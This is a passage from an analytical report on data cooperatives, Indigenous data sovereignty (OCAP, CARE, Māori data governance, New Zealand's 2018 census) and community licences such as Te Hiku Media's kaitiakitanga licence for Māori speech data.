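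Investors expect a return and may ask for board seats, a veto over major decisions or the right to force a sale. Even without these, they can refuse to put in more money unless the cooperative grows. In a data cooperative, the quickest way to grow may be to license data to buyers whom members distrust. Driver's Seat took money from impact investors, who want a social benefit as well as a return, but the terms do not appear to be public. Refusing investors also has a disadvantage. Axios noted that venture capital had let ride-hailing companies cut fares and raise drivers' pay for years, and a cooperative without that money still has to compete with them.

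A single large customer can set the price, the reporting requirements and when it pays. By 2024 the remaining New York drivers depended on rides for disabled passengers. The city's transport authority had contracted these rides out to a company, which subcontracted them to the cooperative. The drivers often faced late payment and poor conditions. They could elect a new board, but any board would have found it hard to refuse the contract that provided their income.

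The invented cooperative from the previous section has the same weakness, because all its income comes from one company. If it instead had ten customers paying 20,000 euros each, it could lose two and still cover its costs of 150,000 euros. Its members could then refuse a customer without closing the cooperative.

Each of the 10,000 members could also pay 15 euros a year to cover the costs. Managers would then have a strong reason to listen to members, who could stop paying. But a fee excludes people who cannot afford it, unless others pay more.

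### The Inference Cooperative

The Inference Cooperative, which the media scholar Nathan Schneider founded in autumn 2026, relies on members' fees and does not pool data for sale. It buys access to AI models from several providers and offers members a chat service and a way to connect their own software to the models. Members can choose models based on privacy, use of renewable energy or public development. Inference is the technical term for running a trained model to answer a request.

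The Inference Cooperative charges dues starting at $5 a month and gives every member $15 of credit each month, according to its website. If all members used their full credit and each dollar of credit cost the cooperative a dollar, dues would have to average $15 a month to pay for the models, before any spending on staff or servers. If a third of members paid $5, the others would need to pay $20 each, and if half paid $5, the rest would need to pay $25.

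In general, the average payment has to cover:

15 × share of credit used × cost of each dollar of credit + other costs per member

If members used only 60% of their credit, the first part would fall to $9. The cooperative also sells extra credit, and may buy access for less than it charges. It does not state what it pays for the credit, so outsiders cannot tell whether current prices cover its expenses. The scheme could also attract too many people who pay little and use a lot, because a member who pays $5 and uses the full credit gets a $10 subsidy each month. Many members pay $15, and the cooperative expects to change its prices as usage grows, and members will decide how.

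*From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* (Schneider, 2026), the founder's account, describes how control passed to members. The original charter gave Schneider all the power but required a change once there were 50 members, which took about a month. Under the new charter, members can adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager. However, the cooperative's legal sponsor is Metagov, a nonprofit research network that Schneider co-leads, so members could dismiss him and still depend on his organisation for their legal standing. Incorporating separately would remove that dependence, at some expense.

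Supporters of platform cooperatives disagree about how much technology the cooperatives' members can afford to own. Tortorici contrasts early optimism that technology would be cheap with the bills in New York. Schneider argues that inference (running a trained AI model) suits a cooperative because it needs little capital at the start and its costs rise with use. He had a basic chat service running within a day or two, and AI agents wrote much of the code that connected existing open-source tools.

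These positions are compatible because Schneider's cooperative rents models that other organisations spent large sums to train, while the New York drivers tried to build their own marketplace. AI agents might now make a dispatch app cheaper to build, but the drivers would still need to attract passengers. But renting models limits what the cooperative's members control. They can change providers or drop a model, but they had no say in the data used to train it. Schneider acknowledges that the models still depend on "stolen data and dirty energy", and hopes the cooperative can demand better as its purchasing power grows. Fifty members paying $15 a month each would bring in $750, too little to influence a large supplier.

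### Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla Data Collective, a marketplace for AI training data, launched in November 2025. It grew out of Common Voice, a Mozilla project to which more than half a million volunteers have contributed speech recordings in hundreds of languages. Some of the communities involved began to ask who profits when AI companies use open datasets. Gillin (2026) reports in *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* that contributors can now share their data openly, require attribution, restrict its use to research or certain places, or ask for payment.

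This gives contributors power over their own datasets, but Gillin describes no way for them to own the organisation or replace its leaders. E.M. Lewis-Jong founded the collective and is its chief executive. Its exact ownership is unclear, but on this evidence it is a marketplace in which contributors set the licence terms, rather than a data cooperative, despite its name. Its contributors are in roughly the same position as MIDATA account holders who have not become members. If the collective raised its charges or changed its rules, they could presumably take new data elsewhere, but they could not vote the decision down.

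### Growth through networks

In *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*, a paper for the Decentralization Research Center and the Project Liberty Institute, a US nonprofit that promotes people's control over their digital lives, Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025) argue that cooperatives can stay small and still share costs. They want cooperatives to "scale out" by forming networks of independent organisations instead of merging. Each would answer to its own members while sharing software, standards and bargaining power. Their main precedent is rural electricity in the United States, where more than 900 cooperatives cover over half the country's land area.

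Cooperatives can spread the cost of software by sharing it. If five drivers' cooperatives had split New York's monthly app bill of $50,000 equally, each would have paid $10,000. Groups in Minnesota and Colorado began to do something like this when they adopted the New York app. But money from New York had already paid for most of the app's development, and the newer groups also needed outside support. Bush Foundation's *Grant For Metropolitan Consortium of Community Developers* (2024) records $982,665 over 27 months to help Minnesota drivers establish a cooperative, or about $36,000 a month. Even with shared software, every local group still has to find members, customers and managers.

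Rural electricity is also an easier business for a cooperative. Households need power and pay for it every month, and federal loans helped the cooperatives to form. Drivers, by contrast, can switch to Uber within minutes, and people who contribute data usually pay nothing. Nicole and colleagues acknowledge the role of public policy and call for similar support now. They also say that organisations founded as data cooperatives are still largely in development. The electricity example therefore shows what a mature network can do, but it is not evidence that data cooperatives can become one.

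A closer precedent is the Credit Union Data Exchange, which US credit unions and two partner organisations formed in 2023. Credit unions are financial cooperatives, and they use the exchange to pool anonymised data that each would struggle to analyse alone. Approved outside companies can pay for access, and the income covers running costs and goes back to the participating credit unions. Credit unions already have staff, revenue and a commercial need for the results, which Driver's Seat's users mostly lacked. But the people the data describes have less direct control over it, because credit union executives make up the exchange's board. A customer who objects to a sale would have to persuade her own credit union to oppose it.

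Small organisations can hand power to their members early, as the Inference Cooperative did at 50 members. User Cooperative, a web browser start-up whose founder contributed a case study to the Project Liberty report, has put off member voting until it has 1.5 million members and $15 million in cumulative revenue. The delay is meant to prevent a hostile takeover, but it would also leave the first million members without a vote on how the company used their browsing data.

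Networks of cooperatives need an owner for the software they share. More than 950 utility and broadband cooperatives own the National Information Solutions Cooperative, which supplies their billing and customer service systems, so they can replace the people who run the software. When the New York drivers fell out with their engineers, the engineers kept the code. If a federation of data cooperatives rented its platform from a separate company, a similar split could affect every member cooperative at once.

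## Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of an Indigenous people to govern data about its members, lands, language and knowledge, even when someone else holds that data. People choose to join a data cooperative, but a Māori child belongs to her iwi by descent and appears in government birth, health and school records long before she is old enough to consent. *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand* (West, 2025) dates the field to a 2016 book, though the field draws on older work on research ethics, cultural property and tribal self-government.

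The argument for it has four steps:

1. Data can help or harm a people as a group.
2. One member's consent cannot settle effects that fall on the others.
3. Indigenous peoples hold collective rights to govern themselves.
4. Authority over data that affects the group therefore lies with the people, acting through its own institutions.

### When data affects a whole people

During the COVID-19 pandemic, iwi used the Te Whata platform to look up Māori vaccination rates by neighbourhood block and decide where to send outreach teams. In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, Kukutai (2024) gives this as an example of data that serves tribal governance. The figures were aggregates, so they didn't expose anyone's medical record.

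Data can also harm a group. In the 1990s researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who hoped for help with diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. The university settled with the tribe in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples.

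Individual consent also failed in this case, because donors thought they were contributing to diabetes research. But even if every donor had agreed to the migration study, its findings would have described the ancestors of tribe members who gave no blood, and opponents of a tribal land claim could have cited the findings.

Data about some members of a group can affect the rest, and this is true of many groups besides Indigenous peoples. A company can use data from some people with diabetes to make guesses about others, but nobody thinks this entitles people with diabetes to a government of their own. An effect on a group also doesn't always entitle it to a veto. If a study finds lead in a town's water, house prices may fall, but the residents have no right to suppress the study. An Indigenous government might also want to hide figures on its own failings. The case for collective control is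 stronger for samples and records that members hand over in confidence than for facts anyone can observe. It also depends on a people's claim to govern itself, which most groups don't have.

### Members who disagree or live elsewhere

In 2023 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published a list of 12 Indigenous rights in data. As West sets it out, the list includes the ability of both individuals and collectives to use data for their own purposes, and a right to refuse certain uses. It contains no rule for a case in which a member consents to a use that her nation has refused, such as giving her DNA to a cancer study. Her genome is her own, but what it reveals about her relatives may also concern her nation.

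One solution is to require both approvals, much as MIDATA requires the agreement of its ethics committee and the account holder. This protects the group but lets officials block a member's access to research that might help her. Another solution is to let her take part as long as the researchers do not record or publish her nation's name. That would reduce the risk to the group but not remove it, since a genome can itself indicate ancestry. Whichever rule a nation chooses, its members need a way to change it, through elections, courts or customary procedures.

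Locklear, Korver-Glenn and Echo-Hawk (2025), in *Resisting the Institutional Hold*, observe that discussions of Indigenous data sovereignty often leave out people who live off reservations, some of whom are not formally enrolled in their nations. More than 70% of American Indians and Alaska Natives live in urban areas, according to Partners In Health's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2024). In the 1950s, federal policy pushed many off reservations with promises of housing and jobs that the government did not keep.

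Tribes have the right to oversee research with their citizens, but it is unclear who should approve a study that recruits them in a city. In *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection*, Spicer (2026) reports on a three-day meeting of 36 people who work on this problem. The participants saw solidarity as a basic reason for tribal nations to review research with Native people, wherever it takes place, and suggested changes to tribal, university and national policy. The difficulty is practical as well as legal, because a clinic in a large city may treat citizens of dozens of nations. A researcher who needed approval from all of them might leave Native patients out, which would deprive those patients of any benefit from the research.

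In New Zealand, the vast majority of Māori record at least one iwi in the census, but those who do not know their iwi, or have little contact with it, have no obvious body to consent on their behalf.

### Knowledge that several peoples share

Neighbouring peoples may know the same medicinal plant or have ancestral ties to the same river. One may want to license its knowledge while another wants to keep it private. Requiring every people's consent gives each a veto over the others, but requiring only one's consent lets that people give away what its neighbours want to protect.

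Local Contexts maintains digital labels for Indigenous cultural and biological material. Communities attach the labels to records in public archives or databases to state where the material comes from and how others should use it. According to Kukutai, three iwi have put labels on a national database of plants, fungi and microbes. One label indicates that several communities have rights in the material, so researchers should consult more than one people, but it gives no guidance on what to do if their answers differ. The labels are not legally enforceable.

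*Māori Data Governance Model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues, 2023) defines Māori data as digital or digitisable information or knowledge that is about, from or connected to Māori, including data about places and the environment. This definition is so broad that it often covers data in which other people also have an interest. Measurements of a river's water quality, for example, could be Māori data but also matter to farmers and towns downstream. Those neighbours have a good claim to see the measurements, even if an iwi should help decide how people collect and interpret them.

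### Rights under the UN Declaration

The main international basis for collective authority is the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Article 3 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination. Article 4 recognises their right to govern their internal and local affairs and to have the means to finance this. Article 31 covers control of cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and intellectual property.

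The Declaration does not mention data, so advocates have to derive data sovereignty from these rights. Kukutai and colleagues argue that self-government means little without it. For example, a tribal government that cannot find out how many of its children speak its language can hardly plan its schools. This argument supports access to data more strongly than it supports a power to stop others using data, except where their use would damage a people's ability to govern itself or take the knowledge that Article 31 protects.

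States also have claims to data about Indigenous people. They run hospitals and censuses for everyone, and a record of a Māori household may also describe a non-Māori spouse. Article 46 of the Declaration protects the territorial integrity and political unity of states, and allows laws to limit the Declaration's rights where necessary to respect the rights of others. The Declaration is not a treaty, and courts can usually enforce it only if domestic law gives it effect. West still thinks such instruments are useful because they set minimum standards and give advocates a common language.

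UN statements on data and AI have the same limited force. The UN special rapporteur on the right to privacy called on governments and companies in 2018 and 2019 to uphold Indigenous data sovereignty. In 2025 the UN devoted its International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples to AI, under the theme "Defending Rights, Shaping Futures", but the theme creates no duties for governments. In September 2026 the magazine *UN Chronicle* published an opinion piece by Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park of the United Nations University, which is not an official UN position. Park (2026), in *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, summarises its argument that Indigenous peoples should have meaningful authority over how others develop and use AI systems that draw on their data, languages, knowledge or cultural materials.

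### OCAP

First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in the late 1990s, while planning a health survey that they would run themselves. The First Nations Information Governance Centre, a nonprofit, now looks after the principles. The table applies them to an invented project in which a university wants to use records from a First Nation's clinic to train a model that predicts complications of diabetes.

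| Principle | What it means | In the diabetes project |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A First Nation collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns her personal information | The university may not pass the records to a company as if they were its own |
| Control | The First Nation can direct every stage of research, from the question to the publication | Its health board could ask for a model that finds patients who are missing out on care |
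| Access | The First Nation can obtain data about itself wherever it is, and decides who else may see it | The board gets the data and the model's results, not just a published article |
| Possession | The First Nation holds the data physically, or chooses a holder it can hold to account | The records stay on the board's server, and the university's researchers run their software there |

Possession makes the other principles easier to enforce. If the First Nation keeps the records on its own server instead of the university's, the board can close the researchers' accounts without having to trust the university or sue it. The First Nation must then pay for security and staff, as a data cooperative does, and a small one may have to share these costs with others or rely on grants.

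A study of homelessness on American Indian reservations in Minnesota follows similar rules on ownership and control. Wilder Research, a nonprofit, obtained approval from tribal governing bodies and worked with a collaborative of tribes to recruit volunteers and conduct interviews. Each tribe is the sole owner of its data.

### CARE and open data

OCAP belongs to First Nations in Canada. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote the CARE principles for wider use:

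- **Collective benefit** means that Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data. In New Zealand, iwi now have a restricted data hub that shows them the uptake of childhood vaccines.
- **Authority to control** means that they should govern it. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have put labels on recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress to state their own conditions for access and use.
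- **Responsibility** means that people who work with the data should show how their work supports self-determination. A university might report its results to an iwi first and train some of the iwi's own analysts.
- **Ethics** means that the rights and wellbeing of the people should come first throughout the data's life. The Stockbridge-Munsee Band of the Mohican Nation uses labels to tell researchers not to profit from its knowledge of plant medicines.

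CARE was a response to the FAIR principles, which many research institutions follow. FAIR data is findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. West points out that the FAIR principles concern the data itself and do not necessarily regulate what users do with it.

DNA from rivers illustrates the conflict. Organisms shed DNA into the water, and a laboratory can sequence it to find out which species live there. If the laboratory puts the sequences in an open database, anyone may reuse them, and a company could find a valuable enzyme in the data without telling the iwi whose river it is. Under CARE, the laboratory would involve the iwi first. One iwi has put a provenance label on river DNA samples that a commercial laboratory collected for a national monitoring project.

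CARE's supporters present it as a complement to FAIR, and the two are compatible because FAIR permits restrictions. A database could let anyone see that the river sequences exist but require permission to download them. Fully open data is harder to reconcile with CARE, because anyone can use it without asking. Once a company has downloaded a file or trained a model on it, the iwi has little chance of regaining control of the data.

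Requiring permission may also make it harder for other scientists to check published results, and an iwi without enough staff could delay useful research by not answering requests. But data sovereignty can mean more sharing. Iwi struggled for years to get government data about their own people, and much of it is still hard to find because agencies have not labelled it as Māori.

UNESCO and the governments of Australia and New Zealand have adopted CARE, according to the Udall Center's *12 Rights of Indigenous Peoples in Data*. The article says the Alliance then drew up its list of rights partly because principles are recommendations that nobody can enforce. But calling them rights does not by itself give Indigenous peoples a court in which to claim them.

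### New Zealand's 2018 census

New Zealand's 2018 census showed that a state can learn a lot about an Indigenous people without asking them. According to Kukutai (2019), 68.2% of Māori returned an individual form, down from 88.5% in 2013. Stats NZ, the census office, had partial responses for another 6.1%. In the population as a whole, 83.3% returned a form, and Stats NZ had partial responses for another 4.2%.

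Stats NZ filled the gaps with answers from the 2013 census and with government records that it could link to individuals. Te Ao Māori News lists birth, death, tax and migration records among them, and puts the resulting interim coverage of Māori at about 96%. Kukutai's figures show where the final information on ethnicity came from:

| Where the ethnicity data came from | Māori | Europeans |
|---|---|---|
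| The person's 2018 form | 70.9% | 88.5% |
| The person's 2013 form | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| Government records | 13.1% | 3.8% |
| Statistical estimates | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Stats NZ therefore took the ethnicity of 29% of Māori from somewhere other than the 2018 form, compared with 11.5% of Europeans.

The repair improved the population count. An independent panel endorsed the methods, and Stats NZ's *Initial Report of the 2018 Census External Data Quality Panel* found that the added records had reduced the undercount compared with earlier censuses, especially for Māori and Pacific people. Requiring each iwi's consent before the government linked records might therefore have left Māori with a worse count and less public funding.

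But the linked records could not properly replace people's answers about their iwi. Stats NZ decided not to publish its iwi data because the quality was poor, and the panel supported this decision. Iwi therefore lost figures about their own members, although Stats NZ later released estimates. The panel concluded that Stats NZ had not met its Treaty obligations on iwi data. It also raised concerns about whether the public, and Māori in particular, had accepted such extensive use of government records. RNZ (2019) reported that the statistics minister, James Shaw, denied any failure to meet Treaty obligations and stressed the high quality of the repaired data. He addressed the accuracy of the count more directly than the loss of iwi data.

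Stats NZ has since made linked records part of its normal method. Its *Report of the 2023 Census External Data Quality Panel* describes a census that combined people's responses with other data by design and had an interim response rate of 88.3%. As the state relies less on people's answers, refusing to fill in a form gives them less power over what it knows. Iwi would need a say in how agencies link and use existing records.

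### The Waitangi Tribunal

Māori base their claim to such a say on the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed in 1840. The Treaty upholds Māori authority over their *taonga*, or treasures, and the Māori data sovereignty network and iwi leaders argue that these include data. The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission, investigates complaints that the government has breached the Treaty.

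The Waitangi Tribunal (2021) examined a Pacific trade agreement that limits governments' power to stop data leaving the country or make companies store it locally. It found that these rules created significant risks for Māori, that the agreement's exceptions did not protect them well enough, and that the Crown had breached the Treaty principles of partnership and active protection. The Tribunal was most concerned about *mātauranga Māori*, the Māori knowledge system, which it did not think the Crown could simply weigh against other trade objectives.

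The Tribunal said the Crown should not decide the right level of protection alone, but recognised that Māori could not do so alone either, and wanted the two to work it out together. This conclusion is narrower than the argument for data sovereignty, because it requires shared decisions over at least some data instead of leaving authority with Māori. The Tribunal made no recommendations, partly because government policy had already shifted, and declined to ask for a halt to further digital trade negotiations.

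Tribunal findings like these do not bind the government. New Zealand's courts can generally enforce the Treaty directly only where Parliament has written it into a statute, so the wording of those statutes matters. In February 2026 the Cabinet agreed to amend the Treaty provisions in 18 of them, as reported in NZ Lawyer's *Waitangi Tribunal report flags violations of Treaty/Tiriti principles*. In July the Tribunal found that the Cabinet had made its decisions without consulting Māori and had breached the Treaty. The government said it would go ahead anyway, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects Tribunal call to halt Treaty Clause Review* (2026).

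### Te Kāhui Raraunga's advice to government

Māori institutions have also written their own detailed rules. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a charitable trust founded in 2019, does data work for the Data Iwi Leaders Group, which belongs to the national forum of iwi chairs. It runs Te Whata, which relies mostly on data from government agencies but lets iwi add their own data privately. The trust's authority to speak for Māori comes through iwi and their leaders, so Māori without a connection to an iwi are less directly represented.

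The trust published the *Māori Data Governance Model* in 2023, under an agreement between the iwi leaders and Stats NZ. Māori data experts designed it for the whole public service. It covers eight areas:

- skills and workforce
- infrastructure
- collection
- protection
- access, sharing and the return of data
- use and reuse
- quality
- classification

Agencies can use the model to check their own practices. Researchers turned it into an audit with 24 criteria and applied it to the government's COVID-19 contact-tracing app. West reports that the app met 7 criteria, partly met 8 and failed 9. Agencies don't have to adopt the model, and officials didn't have to fix the shortcomings the audit identified. West warns that commitments to Māori data sovereignty often come without money, plans or accountability. The foreign ministry (MFAT) has gone further than some other agencies. Its *Māori Data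 Governance Strategy* (2024) includes a governance group and a roadmap.

In October 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga added safeguards for AI. Under these, an agency would monitor its systems for bias, be open about its algorithms, make clear who was accountable, and keep the ability to change or leave a system that proved prejudiced. The agency has to secure that ability before it signs a contract, because it may be unable to leave once it depends on one supplier. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reported that the trust also wanted a single AI policy for the whole government, a public register of algorithms and an independent monitoring body. The trust urged agencies to adopt the safeguards but could not require them to.

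The government's AI framework for the public sector is not binding either. Taiuru (2025), a specialist in AI and data governance, notes in *My View* that the Cabinet preferred using existing mechanisms to passing a separate AI law. The table separates legal duties from agreements and advice.

| Measure | Legal standing | What it means for Māori data |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act 2020 | Binding law | Protects individuals but recognises no collective right to privacy |
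| Data and Statistics Act 2022 | Binding law | Recognises Māori interests in official data and requires the Government Statistician to engage with Māori |
| Mana Ōrite agreement, 2019 | Agreement between Stats NZ and iwi leaders; it is unclear whether a court would enforce it | Commits them to a relationship based on equal authority |
| Waitangi Tribunal's trade report, 2021 | Findings without recommendations | Puts political and moral pressure on the government |
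| *Māori Data Governance Model*, 2023 | Advice | Gives agencies standards they may adopt |
| Government AI framework, 2025 | Non-binding policy | Asks agencies to consider Indigenous peoples, among other things |
| Te Kāhui Raraunga's AI safeguards, 2025 | Advice | Gives agencies conditions they may adopt |

Neither law gives iwi a general power to refuse when an agency wants to use data about their members. On Arnstein's ladder, a duty to engage may amount to consultation or placation. The Mana Ōrite agreement as written is closer to partnership, but it covers only one agency.

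### A Māori storage network

In 2026 Te Kāhui Raraunga launched Te Pā Tūwatawata, a commercial data storage network for Māori organisations. The network is independent of government, and Te Kāhui Raraunga does not need the government's consent to store the organisations' data. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) reports that Māori scientists and engineers built the network with open-source technology. New customers first discuss what they want to store and which protocols apply. The network encrypts the data, and only the Māori groups that submit it have the keys.

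Its design spreads storage across sites in New Zealand, potentially including *marae*, the meeting grounds of Māori communities. By contrast, Te Tumu Paeroa, the Office of the Māori Trustee, which administers Māori land, agreed to use Microsoft's data centres in the country. It presented the deal as a way to connect landowners more closely with their land and the data about it. The servers are subject to New Zealand law, but a foreign company controls them and may have to obey foreign governments.

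Encryption protects data better than a policy does, because outsiders cannot read the data even if the rules change. It also moves some of the risk to the customer. An iwi would need to decide who holds its keys, what happens when that person leaves, and how members can object to how the keys are used. If it lost every copy of a key, it might lose the data for good.

The network is best suited to material that Māori groups already hold or can recover, such as old recordings of elders. It does not affect the tax and health records that the government used to repair the census, and it cannot withdraw material that AI developers have already copied. An iwi can set terms before it shares something new, as Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, does with its own licence. Customers pay for the storage, so who benefits will depend partly on the price, and poorer groups may need a subsidy.

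### Tribal nations and an urban centre in the United States

Unlike Te Kāhui Raraunga, tribes in the United States can make law. The federal government recognises 575 tribes. Traci Morris, a Chickasaw scholar, uses the term "tribal digital sovereignty" for a tribe's government of its whole digital presence. The Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* reports that she distinguishes this from data sovereignty because it also includes models, data centres, contracts and legal codes. A tribe that governed only its data might still depend on an outside company for its internet connection and AI systems.

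Morris advises tribes to put their values into ordinances, contracts and land-use agreements, because leaders change. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Through data governance, tribes protect “digital land” and build tribal economies* (2026), she suggests starting with health and financial data, because people misuse these most and tribes can defend them most easily. If a tribe passed a law banning clinics on its land from using patient records to train AI without tribal approval, it could enforce the law against its own clinic, but probably not against a software company in another state. It would need a contract with the company that included the same condition, and enough money to sue if the company broke it.

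The Tucson Indian Center in Arizona, which has served Native people in the city since 1963, has no such lawmaking power. It provides health care, job training and emergency housing. In *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms*, Baysa, Lopez and Fred recall that for years the center designed almost all its data collection, including intake forms and satisfaction surveys, to answer other people's questions.

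In 2023 the centre and the US arm of Partners In Health, an international health charity, launched a coalition to oversee a data system that Native people would own and lead. The centre wanted to gather information on the community's strengths and needs, and to agree on the meaning of terms such as "health", which the community might define differently from the general population. An advisory council would guide the design. By October 2024 these were still plans, so it was too early to say whether the system would improve services. The centre hoped to use the results to influence policy and public funding.

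The centre has power only over the services it runs. It can rewrite its intake forms, decide what to analyse and refuse requests for its data, unless the law or a funder requires it to report. It cannot make rules for the county's records or consent on behalf of its clients' nations. The council can offer descriptive representation, but clients could not hold it to account without some part in choosing its members.

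An urban centre and tribal nations could divide these decisions. The centre's council might approve studies that combine figures for all Native people in Tucson, since no single nation could speak for everyone in the data. A researcher who wanted to report results for one nation by name would also need that nation's agreement.

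## Licences written by communities

A community licence lets others use a community's data or models on conditions the community sets. Because a broadcaster or a disability charity cannot pass laws as tribal nations can, a licence may be its strongest legal tool.

A licence can rest on contract, on copyright or on both. A contract binds only the people who accept it. If a language association lends recordings to a university under a signed agreement, it can sue the university for a breach, but it probably has no contract claim against a company that gets the files from a student. Copyright applies even to people who signed nothing, so nobody may copy a protected recording without the rights holder's permission. But it protects particular recordings, texts and photographs, not the language itself, so a company can make its own recordings of speakers without the association's permission.

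The law also allows some copying without permission, for purposes that vary by country. The standard licences of Creative Commons, a nonprofit, do not restrict these uses. Where the law lets developers copy works to train AI, a licence clause against training may therefore have no effect on a developer who never agreed to it.

Training makes a breach hard to undo. Each recording slightly changes a huge set of numbers inside the model, and nobody can reliably find and reverse the changes that one recording made. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the data, which the developer will resist if training was expensive.

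### Te Hiku Media's archive

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. It began as a radio station in 1990 and belongs to five iwi. Its staff interviewed elders on air and set up tape recorders at community meetings, partly to keep the region's dialect alive. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), the broadcaster's own history, recounts that elders and other native speakers met in 2013 and passed two resolutions that began its move to digital media. An online archive followed in 2014, which mattered because 84% of the five iwi's members live outside the Far North.

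By 2017 Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of audio, but transcribing it by hand was slow. A speech recogniser could do most of the transcription if it had enough examples of Māori speech with matching text. In 2018, with money from the Ministry of Māori Development's Ka Hao Fund, Te Hiku set out to collect such examples. It ran a competition through its Kōrero Māori app, The Spinoff reported.

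MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that roughly 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech, within 10 days. Te Hiku told contributors that it would look after the recordings as *kaitiaki*, or guardians, and that they would still own their audio. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project, thought only a Māori organisation could have done it.

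Developers of English speech recognisers typically use thousands of hours of recorded speech, so Te Hiku started from an open-source model that Mozilla had released. It later used a free toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that the resulting models transcribe Māori with 92% accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82%. NVIDIA supplied the technology, so it has an interest in a good result. If the accuracy figures count words, the models get about 8 in 100 wrong in Māori and 18 in 100 in mixed speech. A person would still have to check the transcripts, but correcting them should be quicker than transcribing from scratch.

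Te Hiku's control of its data has depended on outside money. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists $15 million in funding among Te Hiku's achievements. The government's business and innovation ministry funds Te Hiku's largest project, Papa Reo, a seven-year programme to build language tools that smaller Indigenous communities can also use. If that money stopped, Te Hiku would keep the recordings but might struggle to maintain the tools.

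### The kaitiakitanga licence

Under its *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence, Te Hiku manages the data people have entrusted to it, and any tools made from them, according to Māori custom, without claiming to own the data. Any benefit goes back to the people the data came from. Te Hiku does not release Māori data openly, so people who want access have to ask.

Outside developers can use some of the tools through the Papa Reo API, an interface that lets their software send audio to Te Hiku's system and receive the results. They do not need a copy of the model. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku remains guardian of the tools, and whoever submits data remains guardian of that data and can choose whether to let Te Hiku learn from it. Kukutai reports that developers must also sign a legally binding agreement not to use the API for:

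- surveillance or tracking
- building collections of Māori text or speech
- mining Māori data
- anything else that is inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles

The licence for Te Hiku's transcription tool, Kaituhi, likewise bans using it to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that term, a competitor could run years of Māori radio through Kaituhi and train its own speech recogniser on the transcripts.

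A court could probably decide whether a customer had built a collection of Māori speech. It would find the licence's final, general ban much harder to apply, especially in another country. The vague wording lets Te Hiku object to harms that nobody foresaw, but leaves honest developers unsure what they may do. Te Hiku describes the licence as "a living license" that will evolve. Te Hiku can offer new terms to new users, but it normally cannot change a signed contract alone unless the contract allows it.

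Te Hiku decides which requests to accept. It gives priority to Indigenous communities and their supporters, according to Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*. Trustees represent the five iwi that own the broadcaster. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, also chairs the governing body of Te Aupōuri, one of the five, according to Harley's *Teaching the machines to speak* (2025). Members of these iwi therefore have a route for complaints. A contributor from another iwi still owns her audio but has no obvious vote on who may use a model trained on it.

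### Protection under New Zealand law

Kukutai argues that Indigenous peoples lack enforceable intellectual property rights over knowledge they own collectively. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and she concludes that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence against misuse. On this view, the law does little to protect a database like Te Hiku's, so Te Hiku has to keep the files itself and make users sign agreements.

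New Zealand copyright covers sound recordings and can also cover a compilation of data, so the files are not free for anyone to copy. But copyright belongs to particular people or organisations, not to a people, so it does not protect the collective interest. It also eventually expires, and it does not cover vocabulary or pronunciation. New Zealand has no equivalent of the European Union's separate database right, which protects the investment in a database even if its contents are not original. Te Hiku's promise to contributors could also complicate a lawsuit. If the speakers own the audio, Te Hiku may need their authority before it can sue someone for copying it.

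Te Hiku's licence also cannot protect Māori-language material that developers find elsewhere. ChatGPT and Claude already write the standard form of the language fluently. Their developers took text and audio made by Māori communities and academics without permission, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), an article in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

### A synthetic voice for three iwi

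That article describes a project at the University of Waikato that tried to settle ownership before release. Te Taka Keegan, a professor there, and his master's student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice that reads text aloud in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Their speaker, the translator and language mentor Ngaringi Katipa, read from books for four and a half hours, then recorded sentences and rare words that a Māori linguist had chosen. After cleaning the recordings, the researchers had 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech, while developers usually want hundreds of hours.

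Vowel length changes meaning in Māori, where *keke* means cake and *kēkē* means armpit. Eng therefore converted the text into symbols for sounds before training, so the model did not have to learn every pronunciation rule from the recordings. He adapted draft Māori rules from an open-source program, eSpeak NG, and compared three open-source models. The best, Piper, can run offline on an ordinary computer, so a community would not have to send its text to a cloud company.

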